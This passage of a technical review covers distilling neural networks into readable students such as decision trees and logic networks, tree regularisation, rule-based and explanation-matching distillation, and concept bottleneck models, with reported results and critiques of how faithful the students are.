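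Later designs try to simplify the nodes. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) penalises the absolute size of the filter weights, then turns the soft choices into hard ones and prunes nodes whose weights are all close to zero. Some nodes end up testing a single input, as in an ordinary tree. Training every node at once causes problems because a change near the top alters which cases reach the nodes below. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) avoids this by growing the tree in stages. With enough nodes, these trees came closer to the original controller's performance than full soft trees of the same size.

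An ordinary tree, which compares one input with a threshold at each split, gains less from a teacher. In *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018) trained such trees to predict all of a network's logits at once, then applied the softmax. At depth 10, the distilled tree classified 86.6% of digits correctly, compared with 84.5% for the better of two trees trained on labels and 99.3% for the network. The corresponding figures on Connect Four were 73.4%, 70.4% and 86.6%. Always guessing a win for the first player would score about 66%. Liu and colleagues report an overall gain of about 1% to 5%, but the gain over the better label-trained tree at each depth was 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points.

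At depth eight, their distilled digit tree scored 81.3%, far below the 96.8% of Frosst and Hinton's soft tree. Most of the difference is probably because each soft node weighs all 784 pixels, while an ordinary node tests only one.

A question about one pixel doesn't tell a person much either. Trees work best when the inputs are already meaningful, as *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (2026) illustrates with cubic equations. The task was to distinguish equations whose roots are all real from those with complex roots. Networks given the raw coefficients were right 98.5% of the time. A tree was right every time, but it relied on someone knowing to supply a certain ratio of quantities computed from the coefficients. The tree used a threshold of 3.999 for that ratio, where the theory gives exactly 4.

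### Logic networks as students

A readable student can also be something other than a tree. In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, Suh and Jha (2026) distil a neural network into a network of logical operations. Its first layer turns measurements into yes-or-no facts, such as whether the level of an enzyme is above 40. Each unit in the middle layers applies an operation like "and" or "or" to two earlier results. For each class, the last layer counts how many of the units assigned to that class are true, and the network predicts the class with the highest count.

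Gradient descent can't choose directly between "and" and "or", so during training each unit holds a weighted mixture of candidate operations and candidate connections. Training alternates between improving the operations and improving the connections. At the end, each unit keeps a single operation and a fixed pair of inputs. The gradient weakens as it passes back through these mixtures, which makes the networks hard to train. Suh and Jha hoped that a teacher's softened probabilities would provide a richer signal than labels alone. Their loss is in effect the one from Hinton and colleagues, with the class counts divided by a constant to serve as logits.

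They tested four variants of the method on 20 tabular datasets, mostly medical and commercial. The best variant beat the undistilled logic network on 17 of them, and the undistilled network was already at 100% on two others. The largest gain was on a liver dataset, where accuracy averaged over the classes rose from 59.4% to 74.9%. On a stroke dataset, every variant made the result worse.

Picking the best of four variants after seeing the test results makes the method look better than it is, though. The variant with the best average rank, which used the teacher only while training the connections, beat the undistilled network on 11 datasets and did worse on seven. On two datasets, the best student was more accurate than its teacher, so distillation there can't have worked simply by copying the teacher's decisions.

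One of the logic networks detects hepatitis C with 93.6% accuracy, using four of the twelve available measurements. For one patient, it counted eight units for "disease" and seven for "healthy". Suh and Jha trace the eight back to three conditions: alkaline phosphatase above 40.62, aspartate aminotransferase below about 55, and gamma-glutamyl transferase below about 36. Doctors usually take high values of the last two enzymes, not low ones, as signs of liver damage, so a doctor could understand this explanation and still doubt the rule. The explanation also leaves out the seven units that counted for "healthy", even though the "disease" units outnumbered them by only one.

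### How large a faithful tree can get

The usual measure of imitation is the agreement rate, the share of n test inputs on which student and teacher give the same answer:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{tree}(x_i) = \text{network}(x_i)\big]$$

It is separate from accuracy, because a tree can copy its teacher's mistakes or disagree with the teacher and be right.

A tree needs many questions to agree with a network that has learned something complicated. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a network that decides how to reconnect parts of a power grid. Their tree, with 100 leaves and a depth of 18, picks the network's top-ranked action in 78.3% of test states and one of its top three in 99.9%. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*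 (2026), each of several cooperating agents has a tree with about 1,800 inner nodes at depth 15, or about 4,200 at depth 20. Few people would want to read a tree of that size, though a computer can check it.

### Penalising the length of the tree

In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) added a penalty to a network's training loss based on the size of the decision tree needed to imitate it, a method they call tree regularisation. The network still makes the predictions. A network usually has many weight settings that predict about equally well, and they hoped that a small tree could imitate some of them.

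To compute the penalty for a given set of weights W, the program runs the network on a set of training inputs and turns each output probability into a yes or a no. It fits an ordinary decision tree that predicts these answers from the inputs, and prunes branches that don't help on validation data. It then counts how many questions each input passes through before reaching a leaf, and averages:

$$\Omega(W) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{PathLength}\big(\text{tree}_W,\, x_n\big)$$

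Suppose 60% of cases reach a leaf after one question, 30% after two and 10% after three. The average decision path length is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. Wu and colleagues preferred this average to the total number of nodes, which would heavily penalize a tree that handles most cases quickly but has long branches for a few unusual ones.

The path length has no useful gradient. If one weight moves slightly, the tree usually stays exactly as it was, and if the weight moves a little further, a whole branch may suddenly appear. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network, called the surrogate, to estimate the path length. Its input is the complete list of the main network's weights. Its training data are weight settings W<sub>j</sub> for which the program has fitted a tree and measured the true length:

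$$\min_{\xi}\; \sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(\Omega(W_j) - \hat\Omega(W_j;\xi)\big)^2 + \epsilon\,\|\xi\|^2$$

Here ξ stands for the surrogate's own weights, and the last term keeps them small. The surrogate's estimate is the penalty in the main network's loss. Because the surrogate is smooth, its gradient can be used to adjust each of the main network's weights to make the tree shorter.

The surrogate has only 25 hidden units, while the main network can have more than 50,000 weights, so the surrogate can't be accurate for every setting of those weights. It only has to be accurate near the main network's current weights. At first there are too few examples, so the program adds some by measuring trees for random weights and for networks trained without the penalty. Later, the main network's weights drift away from the early examples, so the program drops those and retrains the surrogate on recent ones.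 In the hospital and speech experiments, it did this every 25 passes through the data. On the speech data, a pass that included retraining took 3,977 seconds and an ordinary pass took 2,116, for an average of 2,191 seconds per pass.

### Results on hospital and speech data

The experiments used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward from earlier steps. One dataset has hourly measurements from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, and the task was to predict five outcomes, including death in hospital and the need for a ventilator. Another follows 53,236 patients with HIV. The third is a set of speech recordings, and the task was to detect sounds that stop the flow of air, like "b" and "g". The table gives AUC and average path length for two of the tasks. The sepsis path lengths are sums over the trees for all five outcomes.

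| Model | Speech: AUC | Speech: path length | Ventilator: AUC | Sepsis: summed path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision tree | 0.867 | 59.2 | 0.851 | 76.2 |
| Large network, no penalty | 0.962 | 69.0 | 0.878 | 94.2 |
| Large network, moderate penalty | 0.929 | 46.7 | 0.881 | 61.0 |
| Large network, strong penalty | 0.900 | 28.4 | 0.834 | 48.2 |
| Large network, very strong penalty | 0.747 | 22.7 | 0.675 | 26.1 |
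| Five-unit network, no penalty | 0.945 | 49.3 | 0.880 | 45.4 |

On speech, the strong penalty cut the path length by more than half and left the network more accurate than an ordinary tree. Wu and colleagues found that, at path lengths of 20 to 30, their penalty gave an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than standard penalties that only keep the weights small. They consider trees with path lengths of up to 25 small enough to work through by hand, which seems high.

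The last row of the table weakens the case for the penalty, because it shows that training a smaller network can achieve part of the same effect. In the sepsis task, a network with five units and no penalty beat the strongly penalised large network on both measures. On speech, it was more accurate than the moderately penalised network and needed only a slightly longer tree. But the penalty also achieved results that shrinking the network didn't. On speech, none of the unpenalised recurrent networks had a path length below 42. On HIV, where the task was to predict a low count of certain immune cells, a penalty raised the AUC of a 100-unit network from 0.698 to 0.726 and cut its summed path length from 67 to 54.

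With a strong penalty, the trees were also fairly stable. On an artificial dataset, seven of ten training runs from different random starting weights produced trees with the same structure, which matched the rule that generated the labels. With a weak penalty, the trees varied a lot from run to run.

The tree and the network agreed on 81% to 93% of test examples, depending on the task, with 85% agreement on speech and 90% on the need for a ventilator. These figures are less impressive if one answer is much more common than the other. For example, if a network predicts "no" for 90% of patients, a tree that always predicts "no" will agree with it 90% of the time.

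A sepsis specialist looked at two of the trees and found the ventilator tree sensible, because it used breathing rate and oxygen and carbon dioxide levels. The tree for death in hospital was stranger. It predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for some with it. Wu and colleagues took this as a useful hint that the data lacked some important variable. But agreement between tree and network was also lowest for this outcome, at 81%, so the oddity may come from the tree and not the network.

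Path length can also make the whole model seem easier to explain than it is. Wu and colleagues tried combining the network with a hidden Markov model, a simpler statistical model that assumes movement between a limited number of unseen states. They penalised path length only for the network. On the speech data, the combination reached an AUC of 0.913 with a path length of zero, because the network contributed nothing and the hidden Markov model made all the predictions. Explaining those predictions would still require working out what the hidden Markov model's 50 states mean.

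### One tree for each kind of case

Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, concede that they had been "fortunate" in their earlier experiments, and that nothing guarantees that a small and faithful tree exists. They therefore ask experts to divide the cases into regions in advance, for instance by severity of organ failure or by hospital unit. They then fit a separate tree in each region. Doctors already reason differently about different groups of patients, so several small trees may suit them better than one large tree.

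Simply adding up the path lengths of the regions didn't work well. Training could lower the sum by giving the same answer to everyone in one region while leaving another region complicated. Wu and colleagues therefore penalise the region with the longest paths:

$$\Omega(W) = \max_{r}\; \Omega_r(W)$$

This made two regions take turns, one growing more complicated while the penalty simplified the other, and training took about nine times as long. The final version spreads the penalty over the few most complicated regions, which restored the normal training time.

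*Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) tests the idea on artificial data with five regions. An unpenalised network had an accuracy of 83.0% and an average path length of 17.9. With a penalty based on a single tree, accuracy was 84.5% and path length 6.3. With the regional penalty, they were 93.1% and 8.2. On six real datasets, two of them medical, trees and networks agreed on 88% to 91% of examples. One clinician preferred a tree from this method to one trained directly on the same high-risk patients, because the method's tree had more questions about the genetics of the virus.

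The same work reports that the original method was less reliable than the ten runs on artificial data suggest. The surrogate's estimates depended heavily on settings such as the learning rate, and repeated runs often found different solutions. This was partly because the tree-fitting program considered a random selection of inputs at each question, so it could fit trees of different lengths to the same network. Removing this randomness cut the surrogate's average squared error from 0.116 to 0.024.

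### The same answer by another route

Tree regularisation makes a network easier to explain with a tree, but the network still makes the predictions, so the tree is a post-hoc explanation. If the tree replaced the network, it would be a built-in explanation.

Wu and colleagues don't want perfect agreement, because they hope the network will do better than the tree on difficult cases. Those may well be the cases a doctor most wants explained, but the doctor can at least identify them by running both models and comparing their answers. This partly addresses Rudin's complaint that users can't tell when an approximate explanation is wrong.

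However, a tree and a network can give the same answer for different reasons, as in Rudin's COMPAS example. Suppose that in the hospital's records, fast breathing and low blood oxygen always occur together. The tree uses only breathing rate, the network uses only oxygen, and their predictions match for every patient. Then a patient arrives who is breathing fast because of a panic attack and has normal oxygen. The tree predicts that this patient will need a ventilator, and the network doesn't. The tree was therefore a false account of the network even for the patients on whom they agreed.

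*Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes a related failure between networks, where a student and teacher classify an image the same way but disagree after a slight change to it. Many very different scores can also lead to the same yes-or-no decisions. In *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, Kumar (2026) analyses networks with a single hidden layer and proves that thresholding their score can reproduce a simple tree's decisions exactly. But the score itself can't reproduce the tree's abrupt jump from 0 to 1 unless the network becomes infinitely complex, by a measure of how sharply its output bends. Since the trees in tree regularisation learn only from thresholded answers, high agreement doesn't show that they follow the network's confidence or respond to the same changes in the input.

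More data and larger students don't reliably solve this. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports that students often differ noticeably from their teachers even when they have enough capacity for a perfect match. Adding artificial images to the training set raised agreement but lowered test accuracy. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), agreement also never reached 100%, although on small datasets the students that agreed more with their teachers tended to gain more accuracy. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak relationship between agreement and accuracy. A student's high accuracy is therefore poor evidence that it resembles its teacher.

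In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared how the language model GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, a smaller model distilled from it, continue a series of numbers. They identified the circuit responsible in each model and checked it by ablation. Ablating the circuit reduced the teacher's logit margin for the right number over a wrong one from 6.12 to −0.28, and the student's from 3.75 to −0.31. The student had no counterpart to one of the teacher's components, which detects repeated items of the same kind, and it relied more heavily on fewer components. The same tendencies appeared in two other teacher-student pairs. Because a decision tree, unlike these students, is built from different kinds of parts than its teacher, there is even less reason to expect it to compute its outputs in the same way.

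Some researchers have begun using the teacher's internals as well as its outputs. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) adds a loss term that aligns circuits in the student with circuits in the teacher, though both are language models. For trees, *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that builds the tree from the network's internal values, faster than the best known methods for learning a tree from data or from a network's answers. The algorithm assumes that those values already represent the partial paths of some tree in a simple form. A tree built this way would be much more likely to describe how the network reaches its answers, but only if the network meets that assumption.

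## Distilling rules and explanations into a network

When the student is an ordinary network instead of a tree, the teacher can contain a readable rule or supply explanations along with its answers. The student then tends to answer more like its teacher. However, the best-studied case, a rule about the word "but", suggests that the student doesn't also become easier to explain.

### A teacher built from a rule

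In *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016) trained networks to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. Sentences with "but" are hard to classify because they tend to contain both praise and complaint. The part after "but" usually determines the overall sentiment, so Hu and colleagues used the rule that a sentence of the form "A but B" has the same sentiment as B.

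In ordinary distillation, the teacher is finished before the student starts. Here the program rebuilds the teacher at every training step, by taking the student's current predictions and moving them towards the rule. Let p(y) be the student's probability for label y, and let r(y) be a number from 0 to 1 for how well that label satisfies the rule. The teacher's probabilities q(y) are the ones that minimise

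$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + C\Big(1-\sum_y q(y)\,r(y)\Big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far q has moved from p, and the other term charges a price C for breaking the rule. The solution is

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{-C(1-r(y))}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,e^{-C(1-r(y'))}}$$

so the teacher starts from the student's probability for each label and shrinks it according to how badly the label breaks the rule.

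To find r, the program runs the student on clause B alone and takes the probability b that B is positive. The rule combines two statements: if the sentence is positive, then B is positive, and if B is positive, then the sentence is positive. Hu and colleagues score each statement between 0 and 1 and average the scores. The average is (1 + b)/2 for the label "positive" and (2 − b)/2 for "negative".

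Suppose the student gives a sentence a 0.6 probability of being positive but gives the clause after "but" only 0.2. With C = 6, the value used in the experiments, the teacher comes out clearly negative:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Student's probability p | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Rule satisfaction r | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Shrinking factor e<sup>−6(1−r)</sup> | 0.091 | 0.549 |
| Product | 0.054 | 0.220 |
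| Teacher's probability q | 0.20 | 0.80 |

(Hu and colleagues also mention a stricter scoring, in which r is simply b for "positive" and 1 − b for "negative". The values are then 0.2 and 0.8, and the teacher gives "positive" only 0.04.)

The teacher can't correct every mistake. With the averaged scoring, the rule multiplies the odds of "positive" by e<sup>C(b − 0.5)</sup>, which is never less than about 1/20 when C is 6. So if the student gives the whole sentence a probability above 0.953, the teacher's answer stays positive however negative the clause is.

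The student learns from the true label y and from the teacher, with H again standing for cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\pi)\,H(y, p) + \pi\,H(q, p)$$

The teacher's predictions are poor at first because they come from an untrained student, so π starts near zero and rises during training. When π is 0.5, the loss pulls the student towards a point halfway between the label and the teacher's prediction. In the example, if the true label is negative, the target for "positive" is 0.1, well below the student's 0.6. If the true label is positive, the target is 0.6, so the effects of the label and the rule cancel out and the student's prediction stays the same.

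The only readable step of this teacher is the one where a low score for the clause lowers the score for the sentence. The clause's score of 0.2 comes from the student network, and we can't see why the network produced it.

### What the student learned

Either the student or the teacher can make predictions after training, so Hu and colleagues reported results for both. On a standard set of sentences from film reviews, an ordinary network classified 87.2% of test sentences correctly, the student 88.8% and the teacher 89.3%. The gains were smaller on another set of film reviews (81.3%, 81.6% and 81.7%) and on customer reviews of products (84.3%, 85.0% and 85.3%). Training a network normally and applying the rule only to its predictions afterwards gave 87.9% on the first set, so distillation seemed to improve accuracy more than the rule alone did.

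They also trained a network to mark the names of people, places and organisations in text. One group of rules forbids impossible sequences of tags, such as the middle of an organisation's name straight after the start of a person's name. Another rule says that items in a list are probably of the same kind. The F1 score, which counts both missed names and false alarms, was 89.55 for the ordinary network, 89.93 for the student and 91.18 for the teacher. The student achieved less than a quarter of the teacher's gain. These rules connect neighbouring tags, while the student largely chooses each tag independently.

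Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, reran the film-review experiment with 100 random seeds, each giving the network different starting weights. They first trained an ordinary network on labels for whole sentences, without any rule. Its test accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 87.2% across seeds, a spread more than twice the student's reported gain of 1.6 points. They then repeated the original comparison using Hu and colleagues' published code and averaged the results over the seeds. The table gives accuracy in percent.

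| | Reported by Hu and colleagues | Average over 100 seeds | Average, "but" sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.2 | 87.66 | 80.25 |
| Student | 88.8 | 87.97 | 82.17 |
| Ordinary network, rule applied at test time | 87.9 | 88.73 | 89.56 |
| Teacher (student, rule applied at test time) | 89.3 | 88.77 | 89.13 |

Distillation raised accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points on average, or five or six of the 1,821 test sentences. On the 210 or so sentences with "but", it added 1.9 points, or about four sentences. Applying the rule to the ordinary network's predictions added 9.3 points on those same sentences, or about twenty sentences, and with the rule applied, distillation made almost no difference. When the networks learned only from labels for whole sentences, the gain from distillation was not statistically significant.

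Krishna and colleagues also measured how far each network's predictions on "but" sentences were from satisfying the rule. The KL divergence was 0.27 for the ordinary network and 0.26 for the student, so the student was hardly any closer to the rule. The divergence was only 0.13 for a network that was not given the rule but used ELMo, a language model that represents each word differently depending on the rest of the sentence. This network was right on 86.5% of "but" sentences, compared with 79.0% for a student trained on the same labels.

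The student's architecture probably explains part of its failure. Each filter in the network covers a window of a few words, and the next layer keeps only the filter's strongest response, wherever in the sentence it occurred. Unless "but" and "awful" fall within the same window, the network can't detect their order. ELMo supplies that information with each word, and Krishna and colleagues had expected it to help by giving the network more context. If this is right, a better teacher would not have helped much, because the student could not represent the whole rule.

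The rule is also sometimes wrong. Krishna and colleagues asked nine people to rate each "but" sentence in the test set. One reviewer of the film *Wasabi* complains at length, then concedes that it should "go down smoothly enough with popcorn". The dataset's label is positive, as the rule would predict, but five of the nine raters called the sentence negative and four called it neutral. On the sentences that raters found clearest, applying the rule lowered average accuracy. *Feature Extraction Functions for Neural Logic Rule Learning* (2020) reports that distilling the rule lowered performance on the customer reviews, where Hu and colleagues had found a gain.

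Accuracy is an indirect test of whether a network follows a rule. Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly (2022), in *An Analysis of Logic Rule Dissemination in Sentiment Classifiers*, give the example "the casting was not bad but the movie was awful". A classifier could get this right by reacting to "bad", which is in the wrong clause. They used LIME to estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction. They counted a sentence as decided by the clause after "but" if the prediction was correct, the words in that clause contributed more than the words before "but", and the difference was statistically significant. All 16 of their classifiers met this standard on fewer than 25% of sentences, and distillation made almost no difference to those with fixed word representations, for example. In *PERCY*, Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly (2023) extended the test to 40 classifiers, tweets, and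 rules about "yet", "though" and "while". They also replaced LIME with two other explanation methods, and the figures stayed below 25%.

The 25% is hard to interpret by itself. A clause often has only a few words, so a real difference can fail to reach statistical significance, and LIME also makes errors. The comparison between distilled and undistilled networks is more informative because the same test was applied to both. If distillation had taught the student to decide by clause B, its score should have risen.

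### Teachers that pass on explanations

A student might learn more about how its teacher works if it also had to copy the teacher's explanations. Copying only the outputs doesn't seem to transfer those explanations reliably. Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, distilled a large image classifier into a smaller one and measured how much of the student's heat map fell on the object in the picture. They compared each student with the same network before distillation. With 10% of the loss weight on matching the teacher, the share of a coarse map that fell on the object rose by 4.0% in relative terms, and accuracy rose by 1.0%. With 90%, accuracy fell by 2.3%, and the share of a finer map that fell on the object dropped by 20.5%. The finer map's share dropped in all five settings they tried, by about 8% or more.

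The study is small, and Czufarow and Babin report no repeated runs, which matters given what Krishna and colleagues found. They also measured whether the map falls on the object, not whether it matches the teacher's map, so a student could perfectly copy a teacher whose maps highlight the background and still score badly. The result also depended on the student's architecture. A small vision transformer, which compares patches of the image with one another, improved on both the coarse and the fine maps when it learned from other networks.

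Alharbi, Vu and Thai (2021), in *Learning Interpretation with Explainable Knowledge Distillation*, added a part to the student that predicts the teacher's explanation. They explained the teacher with SHAP, a post-hoc method that scores how much each part of an input raised or lowered the output. The scores of single pixels were mostly zero and hard to learn, so Alharbi and colleagues divided each picture into about 19 patches and added up the scores within each one. They then trained a small network to produce this patch map from the picture, with the average absolute difference from the teacher's map as its loss. After that they froze the small network and fed its map, alongside the student's usual features, into the final classifying layers. The loss for the rest of the student was

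$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distillation}} + \lambda\,\|c\|^2$$

where c holds the weights of the last layer after the map and the features join.

On small photographs in ten classes, the teacher reached 93.8% accuracy. A student trained without the teacher reached 89.2%, one that learned from the teacher's outputs reached 90.2%, and one that also had the extra part reached 90.9%. But the extra part made the student 27% larger, and some of the last gain may come from that. The student's explanations were only slightly closer to the teacher's. The mean squared difference fell from 0.027 to 0.026 by SHAP and from 0.025 to 0.024 by Grad-CAM, and stayed at 0.006 by LIME. A cruder score, which checks whether the important patches push in the same direction, rose by 2.2 to 5.9 points. Thirty people compared heat maps from the teacher and the two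 distilled students, and 18 picked the teacher and the new student as the most similar pair, compared with the ten expected from guessing.

The teacher's map estimates which patches influenced the teacher's output, so even a perfect copy of it would not explain this student. The student's classifying layers receive the map as one more input, mixed with ordinary features, and nothing in the loss makes them rely on the patches it marks.

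Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, instead compare the teacher's explanation with the student's own:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{distillation}} + \lambda\,\big(1 - \text{sim}(E_T, E_S)\big)$$

E<sub>T</sub> and E<sub>S</sub> are the two models' explanations of the teacher's predicted class, and "sim" is the cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of two explanation maps and ignores their overall magnitude. If the teacher's map has a value of 1 on a bird and 0 on the background, and the student's has 3 on the bird and 4 on the background, the similarity is 3/5 and the penalty is 0.4λ. Multiplying the student's map by ten would not change the penalty. The maps came from Grad-CAM for ordinary networks. For B-cos networks, whose output is an exact weighted sum of the input, the maps were the weights in that sum.

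The table compares this method with distillation from outputs alone for two ordinary networks of different sizes trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. All figures are percentages, and agreement is the rate at which student and teacher agree.

| Training images per class | Accuracy, outputs only | Accuracy, with explanations | Agreement, outputs only | Agreement, with explanations |
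|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 61.7 |
| 200 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 71.9 | 73.2 |
| All | 71.8 | 71.8 | 81.2 | 81.6 |

Explanations help a lot when images are scarce but hardly at all when they are plentiful, which makes sense if an explanation mainly gives the student extra information about each image. The teacher doesn't have to explain every version of an image. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also computed each explanation map once and cropped or flipped it along with the image, and this still raised a B-cos student's accuracy from 33.4% to 38.7% with 50 images per class. Even with all the data, student and teacher disagreed on almost one image in five.

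Two networks can produce matching maps while computing their answers differently. Heo, Joo and Moon used a very similar penalty to train classifiers whose maps misrepresented how they worked. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also tested whether learning from explanations changed the students' behaviour. In their training pictures, every water bird appeared on water and every land bird on land. The teacher had been separately trained to focus on the bird. On test pictures with the backgrounds swapped, four students of different architectures got 20.5% to 27.5% right after learning from the teacher's outputs alone, and 32.2% to 37.8% after learning from its explanations too. So the explanations changed what the students relied on as well as what their maps showed. But guessing would score 50%, so all four still followed the background more often than the bird.

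Their B-cos students give the clearest evidence that a teacher can shape its student's explanations. One teacher's explanations put 75.7% of their weight inside the box around the object. Its student's put 60.1% there after learning from the teacher's outputs and 71.1% after learning from its explanations. Learning from explanations instead of outputs also raised the student's F1 score from 60.1 to 67.6. In another experiment, a vision transformer learned from a different kind of network. The transformer cuts pictures into squares 16 pixels wide, so as a picture shifts sideways, its explanations normally return to their original pattern only every 16 pixels. After it learned from the teacher's explanations, they returned every 4 pixels, as the teacher's did.

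### Behaving alike without being readable

Even if distillation had worked perfectly, the rule might not have described how the student works, just as a tree and a network can make the same prediction for every patient while using different measurements. A network that reads words in order might have learned to give later words more weight in every sentence, which usually has the same effect as the rule when the sentence contains "but". A sentence like "A delight throughout, unlike the dull original" would reveal the difference, because this network would probably classify it as negative.

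Real student networks do reorganise what they learn. Haskins and Adams compared GPT-2 with its distilled student and found that ablating the number-detecting component reduced the teacher's logit margin by 33% and the student's by 88%. One block in the student combined the work of two blocks in the teacher, and another teacher block, which slightly worsened the teacher's answers, had no counterpart in the student. Someone with a complete and correct diagram of the teacher's circuit would still have had to study the student from scratch.

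Matching input gradients as well as outputs seems to transfer more of the teacher's mechanisms to the student. *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (2026) and Haskins and Adams both cite evidence for this, though Haskins and Adams add that it doesn't guarantee a full transfer.

In Hu's method, distillation removes the readable step. If the rule stays in place at test time, a person can see that the network gave the sentence 0.6 and the clause 0.2, and that the rule then lowered 0.6 to 0.20. Taking the rule out returns the output to exactly 0.6. For this one step, the explanation is built in, and it satisfies the agreement condition from the toy goldfinch network. Hu and colleagues wanted the student to work without the rule because the rule can be slow to evaluate or unavailable. Where the rule is available, there is little reason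 to remove it. In Krishna and colleagues' averages, an ordinary network with the rule applied was also more accurate than the student, at 88.7% against 88.0%.

Explanation-matching has a similar limit. *Learning to Reason* (2026), which trains students to focus on the same parts of a time series as their teachers, describes the result as keeping "the same degree of model interpretability as the teacher". If the teacher is opaque, the student gains little interpretability by matching it. A B-cos student's architecture gives it a built-in explanation with or without a teacher, and the teacher only influences what that explanation shows. None of these experiments produced a student that was readable because its teacher was readable.

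Researchers could have noticed this sooner if they had measured more than accuracy. In *Symbols and Neurons* (2026), Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano reviewed 273 studies that combine deep networks with rules, logic or other symbolic knowledge, 71 of which add that knowledge during training. They found that evaluation methods varied widely, and they recommend reporting how faithful the explanations are and how often the network satisfies its constraints, alongside accuracy. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student's score alone should not count as evidence that distillation succeeded.

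The remaining option is to make the student copy the teacher's internal parts, as in *Circuit Distillation*. The method is meant to transfer particular abilities, not to prove that the two models' circuits are equivalent. Researchers have also tried to connect an ordinary language model to a sparse, more readable one layer by layer, so that a change in one produces a predictable change in the other.

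## Forcing predictions through named concepts

A student network can learn to produce its teacher's explanations while computing its answers in some other way. The architecture of a concept bottleneck model partly prevents this. The model first predicts a list of human-named properties, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the answer from that list alone. A person can read the list, change an entry and see how the answer changes.

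By 2009, researchers were building models that recognised faces and animals through named concepts, but ordinary networks soon overtook these models in accuracy. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave a simple way to turn a modern network into a model of this kind. They resize one layer to have one unit per concept, and add a loss that ties each unit to its concept.

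### Three ways to train the two halves

The first half of the model, g, turns an input x into k concept values, and the second half, f, turns those values into a prediction. Each training example needs a label y and the true concept values c, so somebody has to annotate the concepts as well as the answers. The loss for g, L<sub>C</sub>, measures the error in the concepts, and the loss for f, L<sub>Y</sub>, measures the error in the final prediction.

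Independent training fits g to the true concepts and, separately, fits f to predict labels from the true concepts. The two halves meet only when the finished model receives a new input, and f then has to work with g's imperfect guesses. Sequential training fits g in the same way but trains f on g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's mistakes. Joint training fits both halves at once by minimising

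$$\sum_i \Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

With λ close to zero, this is ordinary training, and with a very large λ it amounts to sequential training. At intermediate values, g can distort the concepts a little when that helps f. In the other two schemes, the task labels don't influence g.

### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested all three schemes on two datasets. The first has 36,369 knee X-rays, and the task was to grade osteoarthritis from 0 to 3. Radiologists use its ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, for this grading. The second has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts. In the table, the knee error is the root mean square error of the grade.

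| Training | Error in knee grade | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (by probe) |
| Ordinary network, concepts as a side task | 0.425 | 16.2% | |

On the knee task, the bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On the bird task, even the joint model made more mistakes than the ordinary network. The network that learned concepts as a side task did best on birds, but its predictions don't pass through the concepts, so changing a concept doesn't affect its answer.

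Koh and colleagues sketch a theory of why a bottleneck can improve accuracy. Suppose the concepts are a noisy linear function of d inputs, and the label is a noisy linear function of the k concepts. The excess error is the part that comes from having limited data. As the number of examples grows,

$$\frac{\text{excess error with independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error without}} \;\le\; \frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}$$

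Here r is the variance of the concept noise divided by the variance of the label noise. With 100 inputs, ten concepts, and label noise with four times the variance of the concept noise, r is 0.25 and the ratio is at most 0.28. The gain depends on the assumption that the concepts contain everything in the input that matters for the label, which will often be false.

The bird concepts are also less informative than they look. Because the original annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings", including crows whose wings were hidden. A network can therefore predict the concepts correctly by recognising the species first. An average error of 3.1% over 112 concepts also means that three or four concepts are wrong per bird.

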